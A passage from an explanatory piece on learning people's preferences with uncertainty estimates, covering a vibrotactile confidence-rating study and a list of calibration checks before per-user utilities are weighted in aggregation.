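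The third reply is to ask people how sure they are. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), 13 people compared Xbox controller vibrations that varied in strength, rhythm and two other settings. Each person made 40 comparisons and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. The model, a Gaussian process, converted each rating into a noise level, with a standard deviation of 9.0 for a rating of 1 and 0.01 for a 5. If one vibration is better by 1 unit of utility, the predicted chance that the person chooses it is 54% at a confidence of 1, 72% at 3, and practically 100% at 5.

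The model correctly predicted 48 of 52 choices (92.3%) in a final test, but each person judged only four pairs, and the pairs were fairly easy. One pair compared the vibrations predicted to be best and worst, and another repeated a pair with the options swapped. Participants also tuned their own favourite vibrations by hand, and the model placed their best ones at the 81st percentile on average. The 40 comparisons took less than 13 minutes on average.

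This shows that people can supply confidence ratings without much trouble, but not that the ratings helped, because there was no comparison group without them. The conversion from ratings to noise was the same for everyone, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It also treats the surest answers almost as hard constraints. The chatbot comparisons suggest a less extreme conversion. Their repeat rates correspond to people picking the favoured answer about 85% of the time when they called it much better, and 71% when they called it slightly better. Stated strength is therefore informative about noise, but even strong preferences in that study were far from error-free.

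### Checks before weighting anyone's utilities

Uncertainty estimates used as voting weights need to be accurate for each person, which most published tests don't check. Checking this requires only simulated users and a modest number of extra questions.

1. Simulate users who break the model's assumptions, with twice the assumed noise, a feature the model lacks or a change of taste halfway through. Report coverage separately for users with few answers and users with unusual weights.
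2. Give every user a few randomly chosen questions and keep the answers out of the model. Score each user's answers jointly, so that a model with false certainty about new users can't pass.
3. Estimate each user's utility differences twice, from separate halves of their own answers and without a prior. Divide the squared gap by the sum of the two reported variances. The average over users should be about 1, and it would be about 3 for the model that assumed three times the true consistency. This check can't detect a missing feature, because both halves share the error.
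4. Include questions that separate features which usually occur together, such as a deep answer with no example, and check the predictions for those questions on their own.
5. Repeat some questions within a session and again weeks later, and compare the two rates of reversal.
6. Find out how large an error in the variances would change the decision. In the choice of a weekly summary for Ana and Ben, precision weighting selects the short draft only if Ana's precision is more than 1.5 times Ben's. The reported ratio is 4. If the model has understated Ana's variance by a factor of 3, the true ratio is 1.33, and the same rule selects the long draft.
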